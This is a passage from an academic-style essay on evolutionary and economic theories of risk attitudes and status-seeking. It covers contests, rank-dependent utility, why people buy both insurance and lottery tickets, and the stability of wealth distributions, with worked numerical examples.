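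More risk without a higher top outcome gives only a partial advantage. Suppose one type has an even chance of 0 or 2, while a milder type draws 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each and 1 otherwise. The first lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the second, and its players are twice as likely to draw 2. A mutant with the riskier lottery wins against a large population of the milder type with probability about 2/*n*, while a mutant with the milder lottery wins against the riskier type with probability about 1/(2*n*). The riskier type therefore prevails about 80% of the time, and a larger population doesn't increase that figure. In random groups of three, the riskier type would take over entirely.

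### Thresholds, relative wealth and the option to stay out

Other models of competition for mates or income lead to different attitudes to risk. Rubin and Paul (1979), in *An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk*, start from the income a man needs to attract or support a mate. According to Collins (2011), in *What is the objective?*, they argue that income below this threshold brings no reproductive benefit, and that a man with one mate needs a very large rise in income to attract a second.

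Suppose the threshold is 2. A young man with a steady income of 1.5 has no mate, so he does better to take an even chance of 0 or 2.4, although this lowers his average income to 1.2. An older man with 2.2 should refuse a fair bet of one unit, because losing would cost him his mate and winning would probably not bring another. The same inherited rule therefore leads the young man to gamble and the older man to refuse. Dekel and Scotchmer's players, by contrast, always choose the same lottery from a given menu.

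Rubin and Paul's threshold does not require rivalry. It is like the threshold for the animal that needs two units of food to breed at all. If it stayed fixed while everyone's income doubled, both men would be above it and the reason to gamble would disappear. But if women are choosing among men, the threshold would presumably rise with incomes, because the number of women would not have changed.

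In Robson's *The evolution of attitudes to risk* (1996), women choose men by relative wealth instead, so doubling everyone's wealth changes nothing. The men choose lotteries over wealth to maximize their number of offspring. Dekel and Scotchmer report that these men choose very risky lotteries if they choose any at all. Their own model suggests that moderate gambles might not last because a small gamble is no longer enough to stand out once everyone gambles a little. If nine men in a group of ten each toss a coin for 0.9 or 1.1, the tenth can win half the time by tossing one for 0 or 2.

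In all these models a player must compete to reproduce. In *Rent, risk, and replication*, Wärneryd (2001) instead lets people with different attitudes to risk choose between a guaranteed income and a risky contest for a rent, a prize that exists whether or not anyone competes for it. They choose according to their own preferences, but selection depends on what they earn.

As a simplified example, suppose a safe job pays 10 and a contest offers prizes worth 10,000 in total. If 500 people enter, they earn 20 each on average, and the kind of person who enters becomes more common. If 2,000 enter, they average 5, and that kind of person becomes rarer. At 1,000 entrants, both groups average 10, and selection no longer favors either. Economists say that competition has dissipated the rent when, as here, entrants earn no more on average than they would have in the safe job.

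Wärneryd finds something close to this. If all attitudes to risk are present at the start, all of them may survive once the population settles, with risk lovers specializing in the contest. Dekel and Scotchmer add that in the unusual case where only one attitude survives, it is the one closest to risk neutrality. That makes sense if selection acts on average earnings, because a risk-neutral person enters only when the contest pays more on average, while a risk lover would keep entering after it had begun to pay less.

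### How far the conjecture holds

The conjecture holds best when many separate groups compete, each group is large, nobody can opt out, and at least one available gamble can yield more than the safe choice. Even then, selection favors long shots rather than risk in general. Between two gambles with the same mean and variance, selection in large groups favors the one with the rare, very high outcome. Selection in pairs can favor the opposite kind, like F, which usually yields a little more than the safe payoff and occasionally yields nothing.

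Contests also favor gamblers more strongly when they gamble on different things. In groups of five, H replaces G when each H player has a separate draw. If all the H players in a group instead bet on the same event, they win or lose together, and a mixed group has an H winner a third of the time, however many H players it contains. A lone H player still wins more than its one-fifth share, but four together win far less than their four-fifths share. H then stops spreading when it reaches about 26% of the population.

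Inheritance is simpler in the model than in most animals, because each child has one parent and copies that parent's choice exactly. If daughters inherited a taste for gambling from a successful father but didn't have to win a contest to breed, their losses from gambling could offset some of what their brothers gained. Dekel and Scotchmer apply their theory mainly to human males. They offer evidence that men inherited this taste from ancestors who competed in such contests, but describe it as indirect at best.

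A taste for long shots would not confirm that history, because it can evolve without any contest. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) studies risks whose outcomes tend to pass from parent to child. Suppose 1% of a type's founders leave two offspring each and the rest leave one. If every descendant gets a new, independent draw, the type grows by 1% per generation and is about 22% larger after twenty generations. If children always inherit their parent's outcome, the lucky 1% double every generation, and after twenty generations the type has about 10,500 descendants per founder. The paper's model also allows imperfect inheritance, and the effect is again largest for lotteries with a small chance of a very good outcome. The types that grow fastest refuse most gambles over consumption, because extra consumption adds fewer and fewer offspring, but they accept gambles skewed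 enough toward a rare large gain.

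## Why selection might produce a taste for status

If high rank brings mates or food, people who want those things already have a reason to pursue rank, whether or not they enjoy rank itself. An evolutionary explanation of a taste for status therefore has to show what the taste adds to ordinary desires and the ability to work out how to satisfy them.

Robson and Robalino offer a general answer by comparing evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows the daily business better, so the owner leaves most decisions to the manager but decides how the manager is paid. Similarly, people have too few children to learn from the number which diet is best, so selection can favor those who enjoy a varied diet and leave them to find the food. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) looks for a similar explanation of why people's utility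 often depends on tempting options they did not choose.

The same argument could apply to rank. Its benefits may take decades to arrive and depend heavily on luck, and the ways to gain it differ from place to place. An inherited liking for rank would help if it left people free to learn what their neighbors respect, and if rank had raised reproductive success fairly consistently in many societies.

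Another possible answer is that a taste for status acts as a commitment, since a person known to hate losing rank may scare off rivals. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* point out that such explanations have a general weakness, because a mimic who showed the same signs but cared only about material gain would do even better.

### Rank as a means to other goods

People may pursue status without having a special taste for it. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, argue that people will act as if they valued rank whenever rank determines who gets goods that markets don't allocate. In their model of marriage, everyone agrees on which women are the most desirable partners, and a woman with several suitors accepts the wealthiest. Parents care about their own consumption and their sons' welfare, but can improve a son's match only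 by leaving him more than other parents leave their sons.

Suppose each family divides 100 units between its own consumption and its son's. Utility is logarithmic, and both generations' consumption has equal weight. Suppose also that having the best match rather than the worst is worth as much as multiplying one generation's consumption by about 2.7. Without competition for matches, every family would leave its son 50. With competition, bequests range from 50 to about 90, with a median of 81. All the parents are equally well off, because any family could have copied any other. The parents of the top-ranked son give up just enough consumption to cancel the benefit of his match, much as entrants dissipate a rent in Wärneryd's model.

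Cole and colleagues also study a version with many generations and unequal starting wealth. Almost every family saves more than it would if matches didn't depend on wealth, yet no family ever changes rank.

The model also suggests a way to test whether people have a built-in taste for relative wealth. Under a different social norm, a man inherits his father's status, and a family whose son marries above or below his station loses its status for good. Families then save exactly what they would if wealth had no effect on matches. This norm can last only if people care enough about their descendants and wealth is sufficiently spread out among the poor, since low-status families have little to lose by breaking it. Under such a norm, concern for relative wealth should disappear if people seek it only for the matches it brings, but persist if the taste is built in.

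*Which Inequality?* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2009) provides another way to distinguish valuing rank for its own sake from competing for the rewards it brings. In its model, people divide an endowment, such as ability or inherited wealth, between private consumption and performance in a contest, and the best performer gets the best reward. People in the lower and middle ranks compete harder when endowments become more equal, because rivals are easier to overtake, but compete less when rewards become more equal. Someone who valued rank for its own sake would also compete harder against closer rivals, but would have no reason to compete less just because rewards had become more equal, so the response to rewards is the better test.

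### What neighbors' consumption reveals

*Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson 2004) models people who have incomplete information about their environment. In the model, selection compensates by giving them preferences that depend on what others consume, which can reveal how much food there is or how long it must last.

Suppose nine foragers each have to guess whether the winter will be long, and each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. The majority of the nine hints is right 73% of the time, so if the others eat according to their hints, a forager can do better by watching them than by relying on one hint. People who could work this out would need no special taste. But if people tend to give too little weight to what others do, selection could favor those who feel uneasy when they eat much more or much less than their neighbors.

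This account predicts that people adjust toward others even when nobody is watching and there is nothing to win, and that they adjust more when others' behavior is more informative. *Crowdsourcing Peer Information to Change Spending Behavior* (2019) tested both predictions by giving consumers information about anonymous peers' spending. The consumers moved toward their peers' spending, and moved further when the information was better. Within a year, those who had spent more than their peers closed 37% of the gap, while those who had spent less closed 9%.

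People competing to outspend one another should have shown the opposite asymmetry, so the observed asymmetry is good evidence that information matters. It is weaker evidence for an evolved taste, because ordinary learning would also make people adjust to useful information.

### A scale that moves with the neighbors

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) assume that happiness has a minimum and a maximum, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. They then work out which happiness function would lead to the best choices given these limits.

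Suppose a forager can pick fruit in two places, which yield 10 and 9 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms in each. If happiness rises steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilograms, the two places differ by only 0.01 in expected happiness. A forager who can't detect differences below 0.05 can't tell which place is better. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 kilograms, the better place makes the forager happy 50% of the time and the worse one 31% of the time. The difference in expected happiness is then 0.19, which the forager can easily detect.

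This only works if the jump is in the right place. In a season when the two places yield 50 and 49 kilograms, both harvests will almost always exceed 10, so a forager with the jump at 10 can't tell the places apart. Rayo and Becker show that if the forager's perception is nearly perfect, the best benchmark is the expected harvest from the best available choice, so the benchmark has to move as conditions change.

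Peers help to set the benchmark because they share the same weather. Subtracting their average harvest removes the luck that affected everyone and leaves a better measure of the forager's own choice. (Firms do something similar when they pay workers for performance relative to colleagues.) If a forager's personal luck also persists from day to day, the best benchmark in one version of the model is

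own last harvest + peers' average now − peers' last average.

Suppose everyone has been picking 10 kilograms, and the peers' average rises permanently to 12. For a forager who still picks 10, the benchmark is 12 on the first day and 10 from then on, so the peers' success hurts only briefly. In the marriage model, a richer neighbor's advantage should continue to matter if the neighbor keeps winning the better match. This difference is another way to distinguish the accounts.

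Several economists conclude from happiness surveys that people get used to their own income and that, beyond basic needs, income matters mainly in comparison with others. The negative weight on peers' past income also helps explain this pattern. Suppose the benchmark rises by 1 for every unit of peers' current income and by 0.5 for every unit of a person's own past income. If everyone's income permanently rose by one unit, the benchmark would eventually rise by 1.5, and everyone would become less happy. A weight of −0.5 on peers' past income limits the benchmark's rise to 1, so happiness eventually returns to its original level.

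### Comparing and gambling

These accounts lead to different predictions about risk. Families in the marriage model cannot gamble, but those in the example above would want to. A son who inherits 70 is richer than about 17% of his rivals. If his parents take a fair bet that leaves him with either 60 or 80, he is richer than 4% or 45% of them, which averages about 24%. The better match he can expect outweighs the disadvantage of putting his consumption at risk.

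The same is true of any fair bet between the lowest and highest bequests. Parents in the example are equally happy with every bequest in that range, even though each further unit they give up reduces their utility by more than the last. So each further unit must also bring more benefit than the last, which makes the value of a bequest convex. This depends on how rivals' wealth is distributed, which would change if many families gambled. Hopkins and Kornienko cite a related result by Becker, Murphy and Werning (2005), in whose model of status people willingly take lotteries that make wealth more unequal. An inherited taste for rank would create the same incentive to gamble if utility rose with rank in the same way.

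Samuelson's account predicts that people will compare themselves with their neighbors and imitate them. Someone who treats neighbors' consumption as information should gamble if the neighbors' behavior suggests that gambling is worthwhile, but has no reason to try to overtake them.

The happiness model is harder to classify. In an earlier draft, Rayo and Becker describe their function as an extreme version of the S-shaped curve in prospect theory, which holds that people often seek risk when they face losses. With a benchmark of 10 kilograms, a sure 9 brings no happiness, while an even chance of 6 or 12 brings happiness half the time. An even chance of 0 or 10 also brings happiness half the time, although it averages only 5 kilograms. A forager who took that bet would lose a lot of food on average, so selection would probably have favored a different function if foragers had often been able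 to choose their risks. In the model they can't, because every option carries the same amount of luck. The model therefore explains comparison with others, and any gambling below the benchmark would be a side effect. It doesn't explain a desire to be first, since a forager already above the peers' average gains no happiness by overtaking anyone else.

### Does status raise reproductive success?

An inherited taste for rank would be more plausible if high-ranking people had usually left more children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) is the broadest test of this for men, combining 288 results from 46 studies. Its measures of status include physical strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. The average correlation between status and reproductive success is 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), so status accounts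 for less than 4% of the variation.

The link between male rank and mating success is much stronger in other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put it at 0.80 on the transformed scale they use for averaging, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. (At 0.19 the two scales barely differ.)

The human figure varies with the marriage system and the measure of success. A positive number in the table means that higher status goes with a better outcome.

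| Measure of success | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving offspring | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Total births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Lower offspring mortality | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife quality, such as age or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The estimate is about the same for foragers (0.18), small-scale gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18). Von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected that status might matter less among foragers, who are often egalitarian and whose way of life most resembles that of early humans. The estimate for herders is 0.29, but with only 15 results the difference is not significant. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, a later comparison of 90 human populations, similarly found that inequality in reproduction varies little with how people get their food.

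The type of status makes almost no difference to the average either. This fits the idea that people have a general taste for rank and learn what earns it locally. Among the BaYaka, foragers in Central Africa, *Polygyny without wealth* found that popularity in gift-giving games predicted which men had more than one wife, and these men had more living children for their age. The same source of rank can also be linked to having more children in one society but not in another. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite studies in which warriors had more surviving children among the Yanomamö but not among the Waorani, although both are Amazonian peoples who live by gardening.

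Correlations like these don't show that selection favored a desire for status. Healthy men may both win respect and father more children, and a large family may bring allies and influence. Even if status causes reproductive success, selection on the desire for it will be weaker than the correlation suggests, because wanting status doesn't guarantee getting it. If the desire has a correlation of 0.3 with the status a man achieves, and affects his reproduction only through that status, its correlation with reproductive success is about 0.06.

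Selection that weak could still have large effects over time. If 30% of the variation in the desire is heritable, and the standard deviation of men's offspring numbers equals their mean, the breeder's equation predicts that the average desire would rise by one standard deviation in about 60 generations. The rise would take about 120 generations if the desire had no effect on women's reproduction. The calculation ignores any harm that pursuing status does to survival or reproduction, which could slow or stop the rise.

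It is also unclear whether rank itself matters. A wealthy man outranks his neighbors, but he also has more food, and the two are hard to separate within a single society. If food were the main reason, status should be strongly linked to the survival of children, but in the table it is more closely linked to births and mating success. Those links are more likely to depend on relative position, because men compete for a limited number of wives. However, many child deaths have causes that no father could prevent, which would weaken the link with survival even if food were the main reason.

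Anthropologists distinguish two sources of rank: dominance, the ability to harm others, and prestige, the respect people give to those with useful skills or qualities. Von Rueden and Jaeggi warn that their measures mix the two, since a strong man may be both a threat and a valuable ally. Studies of the Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, measured them separately. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, both dominant and prestigious men had more children within marriage for their age and more affairs, but only prestige was associated with lower child mortality. Prestigious men also married women who had started having children earlier, which is probably the main way status increases reproductive success in this society. Gambling might make a man wealthy, but it seems less likely to earn him a reputation for skill or good judgment.

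Low-fertility societies provide a weaker test. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that contraception weakens the link between sex and having children, so researchers in industrialized countries often count sexual partners instead of offspring. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report that richer men in such countries have somewhat more children, largely because poor men are more likely to have none. That pattern could reflect a minimum income for starting a family, like the threshold in Rubin and Paul's model. If so, a man whose income was above the minimum would have little reason to care about rank.

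## Why the same person buys insurance and lottery tickets

A taste for rank might also help explain why many people both insure their homes and buy lottery tickets, an old puzzle in economics. Both purchases usually cost more than they pay out on average, so buying insurance suggests an aversion to risk, while buying a lottery ticket suggests a liking for it. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage took up the puzzle in 1948. *Wobbly Utility* recounts that they thought the combination far too common to dismiss as an oddity, since many governments raised money through lotteries.

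A person with concave utility would buy insurance but not lottery tickets, and a person with convex utility would do the reverse. Alfred Marshall believed that each extra unit of money is worth less than the last, so he concluded that people do not maximize utility when they take risks. Friedman and Savage kept expected utility but proposed a utility curve that is concave in some ranges and convex in others.

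### A curve in three parts

Friedman and Savage's utility curve is concave at low wealth, convex over a middle range and concave again at the top. A person near the upper end of the first concave section insures against large losses, because a loss would move them down that section. The same person may buy a ticket with a large prize, because winning would carry them across the convex section. The upper concave section helps to explain why lotteries offer several prizes. If utility stayed convex all the way up, players would prefer a single enormous prize.

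Friedman and Savage suggested that the shape came from social class. They sketched a society with two classes, as Ray and Robson (2012) describe in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking*. Extra wealth is worth less and less within either class, but more and more when it lifts someone from the lower class to the upper. *Wobbly Utility* gives the example of a workman who has $30,000 and needs $5,000 more for the down payment on a home in a better neighborhood. He insures what he has and gambles for the rest. Buschena and Zilberman (1992) later developed the class explanation rigorously in *Risk Attitudes Over Wealth Under Discrete Status Levels*.

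The curve's obvious weakness is that its bends sit at fixed amounts of wealth. If the workman's grandchildren all have $100,000, they are well past the convex part and should have no interest in lotteries. Ray and Robson point out that a general rise in wealth should also make people less interested in insuring against large losses. They credit the economist Harry Markowitz with an early and forceful critique in 1952. According to a talk abstract from the University of Oxford, Markowitz's own theory makes utility depend on how far wealth departs from its customary level. Under this theory, people insure and gamble much as before once they are used to being richer.

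### Letting other people's wealth bend the curve

Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, ties the curve to other people's wealth instead. Everyone in the model has the same tastes and is risk-averse over wealth itself, but also cares about rank. Robson suggests, not very solemnly, that the concern might go back to cavemen whose mammoth kills won them better dinner companions. In the simplest version, a person with wealth *w* has utility

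*V*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) + *kF*(*w*).

Here *u* is an ordinary concave utility function, *F*(*w*) is the fraction of the population with less than *w*, and *k* measures how much rank matters. The density *f*(*w*) measures how crowded the population is at each level of wealth. A person who gains a little wealth overtakes others in proportion to *f*, so the slope of *V* is *u*′ + *kf*. The curvature is the rate at which that slope changes:

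*V*″(*w*) = *u*″(*w*) + *kf*′(*w*).

The first term is negative because people are risk-averse over wealth. The second is positive wherever the density of people at each wealth level rises with wealth. If the density rises fast enough, the sum is positive and people accept fair bets they would refuse based on *u* alone, because winning moves them past more people than losing the same amount would put ahead of them.

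Suppose the distribution has a single peak. Above the peak the density falls, so both terms are negative. Near zero wealth, the negative term from *u* outweighs the other if *u* is concave enough there. Any convex range must therefore lie below the peak, and there is one if *k* is large enough. This gives the shape that Friedman and Savage wanted without assuming that anyone's taste for wealth itself has a convex section. Since incomes and wealth usually have a long upper tail, the peak tends to lie below the median, which would put the convex range in the poorer half of the population.

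### A worked example

Let *u* be the natural logarithm of wealth, *w*, and let *k* be 4. Wealth runs from 0 to 2, with a density of *w* up to 1 and 2 − *w* above 1, so the density peaks at the median, 1. When *w* is below 1, the second derivative of utility is −1/*w*² + 4, which is positive only if *w* is above 0.5. When *w* is above 1, it is −1/*w*² − 4, which is always negative. Utility is therefore convex only between 0.5 and 1.

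Someone in the middle of that range, with 0.75, can bet 0.25 on a fair coin. Winning would move them past 21.9% of the population, and losing would drop them behind 15.6%. They would refuse the bet if only the logarithm mattered, but the possible gain in rank exceeds the possible loss by enough that betting raises their expected utility from 0.84 to 0.90.

The table shows three choices for a person with wealth of 0.5, who is richer than one person in eight. The first is whether to insure against a 10% risk of falling to 0.1, at the fair premium of 0.04. The second is whether to pay 0.02 for a fair lottery ticket with a 1-in-26 chance of raising their wealth to 1. The third is whether to buy such a ticket after paying for the insurance, when the fair chance of winning is 1 in 28.

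| Choice for a person with 0.5 | Expected utility if they buy | Expected utility if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | −0.353 | −0.402 |
| Lottery ticket, with no other risk | −0.186 | −0.193 |
| Lottery ticket, once insured | −0.347 | −0.353 |

The person buys every time, so one set of tastes leads to both purchases. They would even pay about 0.052 for the insurance, 30% more than the fair premium.

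This person is at the edge of the convex range and likes the ticket because winning would move them across it. Other people outside the range will also take a fair bet if it is large enough to move them across. In the example, more than half the population, everyone with between about 0.33 and 1.13, would accept some fair bet. Those above the peak prefer the reverse of a lottery, a bet with a very likely small gain and a small risk of a large loss.

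Suppose everyone's wealth doubles. Ranks stay the same and the logarithm of wealth rises by the same amount for everyone, so each person makes the same choices as before, with all the sums doubled. If the original utility curve stayed fixed in absolute wealth, their choices would change. The person who used to have 0.5 would now have 1 and face a 10% risk of falling to 0.2. Their expected utility would be 1.61 with fair insurance and 1.65 without it, so they would stop buying insurance.

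Markowitz's customary wealth also passes this test. The two theories differ when other people's wealth changes and one's own doesn't. In the example, a person with wealth of 1.5 refuses every fair bet. If everybody else's wealth doubles, the convex range moves to between 1 and 2, and this person now wants to gamble. In Markowitz's theory, their willingness to gamble stays the same because their own wealth hasn't changed.

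The example works only if people care strongly about rank. With *k* at 4, rising from the bottom of society to the top is worth as much as multiplying one's wealth by 55. With this distribution, people accept a fair bet only if *k* is above 1, meaning the same rise is worth more to them than multiplying their wealth by 2.7.

A more serious problem is how reckless the middle of the distribution becomes. The person with 0.75 will stake a third of their wealth on a coin, and the person with median wealth turns down fair insurance against a 10% risk of losing four-fifths of everything they own. Few people behave like that. Rank frees the curve from absolute wealth, but it keeps the convex stretch, and anyone living on that stretch should want large risks as well as lottery tickets. (Gambles on that scale would also change the distribution of wealth, and Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution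 of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, the published article, adds that the outcome may be inefficient.)

### Does each step up have to be worth more than the last?

Ray and Robson, looking back on the 1992 article, write that the three-part curve arises easily when utility is concave in wealth but convex in status. Convexity in status means that people value a move from the 90th percentile to the 91st more than a move from the 10th to the 11th. The 1990 working paper gets the result without this assumption. In its simplest version, as in the example, every percentile is worth the same.

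The paper's general formula shows why. If utility *U* depends in any smooth way on wealth *w* and rank *N*, the curvature is

*V*″ = *U*ww + 2*U*wN *f* + *U*NN *f*² + *U*N *f*′,

where the letters after each *U* show which variables one differentiates by. Convexity in status makes the third term positive, which helps. But only the last term contains the slope of the density, and a steep enough rise in density outweighs the other three whatever their signs. Even a mildly diminishing value of rank will do. If one replaces 4*F* in the example with 4*F*^0.75, utility is still convex between about 0.68 and 1.

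The assumption that rank enters utility linearly affects the prediction of who gambles. Under it, utility can be convex only below the peak of the density. If people valued high ranks much more than middling ones, the third term could outweigh the falling density, and some well-off people would want fair bets too.

### Other reasons to buy a ticket

Real lottery tickets are a much worse deal than the fair bets in the model. The person with 0.5 will buy the ticket in the example only if it returns at least 92% of its price on average. Even someone who cared only about rank would need a return of at least 66%. Lotteries commonly return less than that, often only about half.

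Jackpots are also hard to explain this way. If the fair ticket offered a chance of reaching 2, the top of the distribution, the person with 0.5 would refuse it. A prize that lifts the winner just past the crowd raises their rank a lot, while a larger prize adds little more rank and, because the ticket is fair, makes winning less likely. The model seems better suited to someone who risks their savings on opening a shop than to someone who hopes to win millions.

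Probability weighting fits both facts better. Suppose a person values every dollar equally but treats a chance of 1 in 1,000 as if it were 5 in 1,000. They will pay up to $5 for a ticket that might win $1,000, and up to $5 to insure against an equally unlikely loss of $1,000, though each pays out $1 on average. The same distortion explains why they would buy both at unfair prices, and it should do so whatever their rank. Prospect theory combines this kind of weighting with separate treatment of gains and losses, and *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation* uses it to explain choices that do not fit Markowitz's theory.

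The evidence for such weighting is mixed. *Risky Curves* (Daniel Friedman and Sunder, 2011) describes a 1955 experiment in which Ward Edwards estimated utility and probability curves for five male students and used them to predict later choices between bets. The predictions were far better than guessing, mainly because of the probability curves. The utility curves were nearly straight for several students, and none departed consistently from risk neutrality. But the book also cites a study by Harbaugh and colleagues in which young children gave unlikely events too little weight, which would make lottery tickets less attractive, and adults showed no such distortion.

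People may also buy lottery tickets for fun. A ticket gives its owner a few days of pleasant daydreams, which would explain why so many people buy one or two at bad odds but don't want to stake a third of their wealth. This doesn't explain why they buy insurance, but ordinary concave utility already does. The daydream account also leaves open why imagining a win is so enjoyable, and the thought of outranking the neighbors could be part of the reason.

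The workman who wants a house may have another reason to gamble. He can't buy half a house, so extra money is of limited use to him until he has the whole down payment. Like the income threshold in Rubin and Paul's model, this could tempt him to gamble even if he didn't care about rank. If this is why people gamble, easier credit should reduce demand for lottery tickets, because a loan is a more reliable way to get a house. This explanation isn't fully separate from rank, though, because the price of homes in the best neighborhoods tends to rise with the incomes of the people who want them.

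### Who buys the tickets

Robson cites data from Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook (1987) suggesting that poorer people spend a higher fraction of their wealth on lotteries. This fits a model in which the convex range lies below the peak, but is weak evidence for that model. If everyone spent $200 a year on tickets for fun, that would be 1% of a $20,000 income and 0.2% of a $100,000 income. The share would fall as income rose even if rich and poor were equally interested in gambling.

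The declining share doesn't test a more specific prediction of the model, that interest in gambling rises with wealth at first and then falls. In the worked example, the poorest 5% refuse every fair bet because they can't afford to lose and there are few people just above them to overtake. Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, objects that earlier models of rank generally predict that people in the middle of the wealth distribution are the most eager to gamble, whereas evidence from sport and finance points to those who are behind. In Hopkins's own model, where people compete for unequal rewards, the poorest can be the ones who want to gamble.

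Experiments have not found a reliable link between wealth and attitudes to risk. Friedman and Sunder review a study by Hans Binswanger, who offered more than 100 farmers in India a choice of eight bets, from a sure 50 points to an even chance of 0 or 200. Luck in earlier rounds was the only significant influence on their choices; wealth, schooling, age and caste had no significant effect. These results don't rule out Robson's curve, because a statistical test for a steady effect of wealth could miss a pattern that rises and then falls. Laboratory stakes are also usually too small to change anyone's rank, and over small changes in wealth even a strongly bent curve is almost straight.

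Friedman and Sunder conclude more broadly from sixty years of such work that none of the many utility curves researchers have fitted to people's choices has proved useful for predicting new choices. In the Philippines, for example, measured risk preferences did not predict how much fertilizer farmers would use on their rice. Friedman and Sunder propose studying the opportunities people face, which an outsider can potentially observe, instead of hidden curves. Robson's theory partly does this, since one can measure how the density of the population changes with wealth. But its predictions also depend on *k* and *u*, which an outsider can only infer from the choices the theory is supposed to explain.

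## How gambling for rank and the distribution of wealth shape each other

Large gambles make people richer or poorer, which changes the distribution of wealth that made gambling attractive. If utility depended only on a person's own wealth, as on Friedman and Savage's curve, people in the range of wealth where the curve is convex would keep gambling until they left it, and the middle of the distribution would tend to empty. When utility depends on rank, the convex range changes as people leave it, because a gain in wealth raises rank less where there are fewer people to overtake. Robson points out that gambling can therefore stop while society still has a middle class.

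### Why near-equality is unstable

Suppose everyone has wealth of 1, and utility is the square root of wealth plus rank, where a person who ties with everybody has a rank of one half. Each person's utility is 1.5. One person then takes a fair bet with a 99% chance of gaining 0.001 and a 1% chance of losing 0.099. Winning barely changes their wealth but puts them ahead of everyone else, so the bet raises their expected utility to 1.99. If everyone takes the same bet, most win and tie again at 1.001, and the next person to edge ahead gains almost as much.

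A nearly equal distribution has the same problem, because the density of people must rise steeply somewhere. Robson calls a distribution stable if it gives nobody a reason to take a fair bet. If utility is *u*(*w*) + *kF*(*w*), as in the simplest version of the model, and the density *f* is smooth, stability requires that at every level of wealth

*kf*′(*w*) ≤ −*u*″(*w*).

The density can rise with wealth, but only as fast as people's aversion to risking wealth itself allows. With logarithmic utility and *k* equal to 4, the largest stable slope is 1/(4*w*²), which is 1 at a wealth of 0.5 and 0.25 at a wealth of 1. In the earlier example, the slope was 1 up to a wealth of 1, so it exceeded this limit between 0.5 and 1, and people in that range wanted to gamble.

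A wealth distribution can be stable without being fair. If the density falls continuously from the lowest wealth level upward, the distribution always meets the condition for stability. Robson calls such distributions pyramidal and suggests that feudal societies may have had them.

### The cost to those overtaken

Gamblers ignore how their wins and losses affect other people's rank. In the earlier example, a person with wealth of 0.75 bet 0.25 on a fair coin, which raised their expected utility by 0.066. The bet raised their rank by 3.1 percentage points on average and lowered everyone else's by the same amount in total. This reduced the others' combined utility by 0.125, so the sum of utilities fell by 0.059. The sum fell because the gambler's gain in rank came entirely from other people, while no one gained the utility that the gambler lost by risking wealth.

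Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient if some feasible alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Banning the bet would raise the sum of utilities, but it isn't such an alternative because it would hurt the gambler. However, the others could in principle pay the gambler not to bet and leave everyone better off, because the gambler's gain is worth about 0.05 and the others' net loss about 0.19 when converted into wealth at each person's own marginal utility. Robson proves a general version of this result by constructing bets that are Pareto-inefficient even though both sides accept them willingly.

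Some gambling can benefit everyone, however. If higher status makes extra wealth more valuable, a sufficiently equal distribution is Pareto-inefficient, and Robson shows that well-chosen gambles over wealth and status improve on it. If status doesn't make wealth more valuable, every distribution without gambling is efficient, and an equal one gives the highest sum of utilities.

Robson proposes taxing winners for the rank they take from others and compensating losers for the rank they give up. People considering a bet would then weigh only the direct value of wealth. In the simple version of the model, people below the peak of the wealth density would pay a net tax on their bets, while some richer people would receive a subsidy. If the original distribution is efficient, the scheme removes the reason to take any fair bet, so nobody pays the tax. A government would have to know how much people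 care about rank to set the rates, so the scheme is more useful for understanding the problem than as a policy.

### Saving pulls families together and gambling spreads them apart

Even a stable distribution may not last if something keeps making families more equal. In Ray and Robson's model, each generation inherits wealth, can gamble some of it, and divides what it then has between consumption and investment for its children. People care about how much they consume and how they rank in consumption. Investment has diminishing returns, so an extra unit invested yields more for a poor family's children than for a rich family's.

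Suppose every family invests the same fraction of its wealth, and the children's wealth is proportional to the square root of the investment. A family that starts with 16 times as much wealth as another has 4 times as much in the next generation, then twice as much, then 1.4 times as much. Without gambling, everyone would end up nearly equal, and a family could pass almost the whole population by consuming slightly more.

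Ray and Robson prove that families instead converge to a steady state with permanent gambling. In that state, all families begin each generation with the same wealth and invest the same amount, *k*, at which the marginal return multiplied by the weight they put on the next generation equals 1. They gamble with the rest, so their lifetime consumption ends up unequal.

The amount of gambling must leave utility, including rank, linear over the range in which people gamble, which means that the gains in rank exactly cancel the aversion to risk. If utility were convex anywhere, people would want to gamble more and the distribution of wealth would change again. If it were strictly concave over the range of a gamble, people would refuse that gamble.

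This is easiest to see when utility is √*c* plus rank and each person has an average of 17/12 to consume. In the steady state, everyone can take the same lottery, in which the chance of ending up with *c* or less is

*F*(*c*) = (√*c* − 1/2)², for *c* between 1/4 and 9/4.

Because everyone takes this lottery, *F*(*c*) is also the rank of a person who consumes *c*. Total utility is then √*c* + (*c* − √*c* + 1/4) = *c* + 1/4. The table includes one level of consumption below the lottery's range and one above it.

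| Consumption | Square root | Rank | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| 2.25 | 1.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 3.00 |

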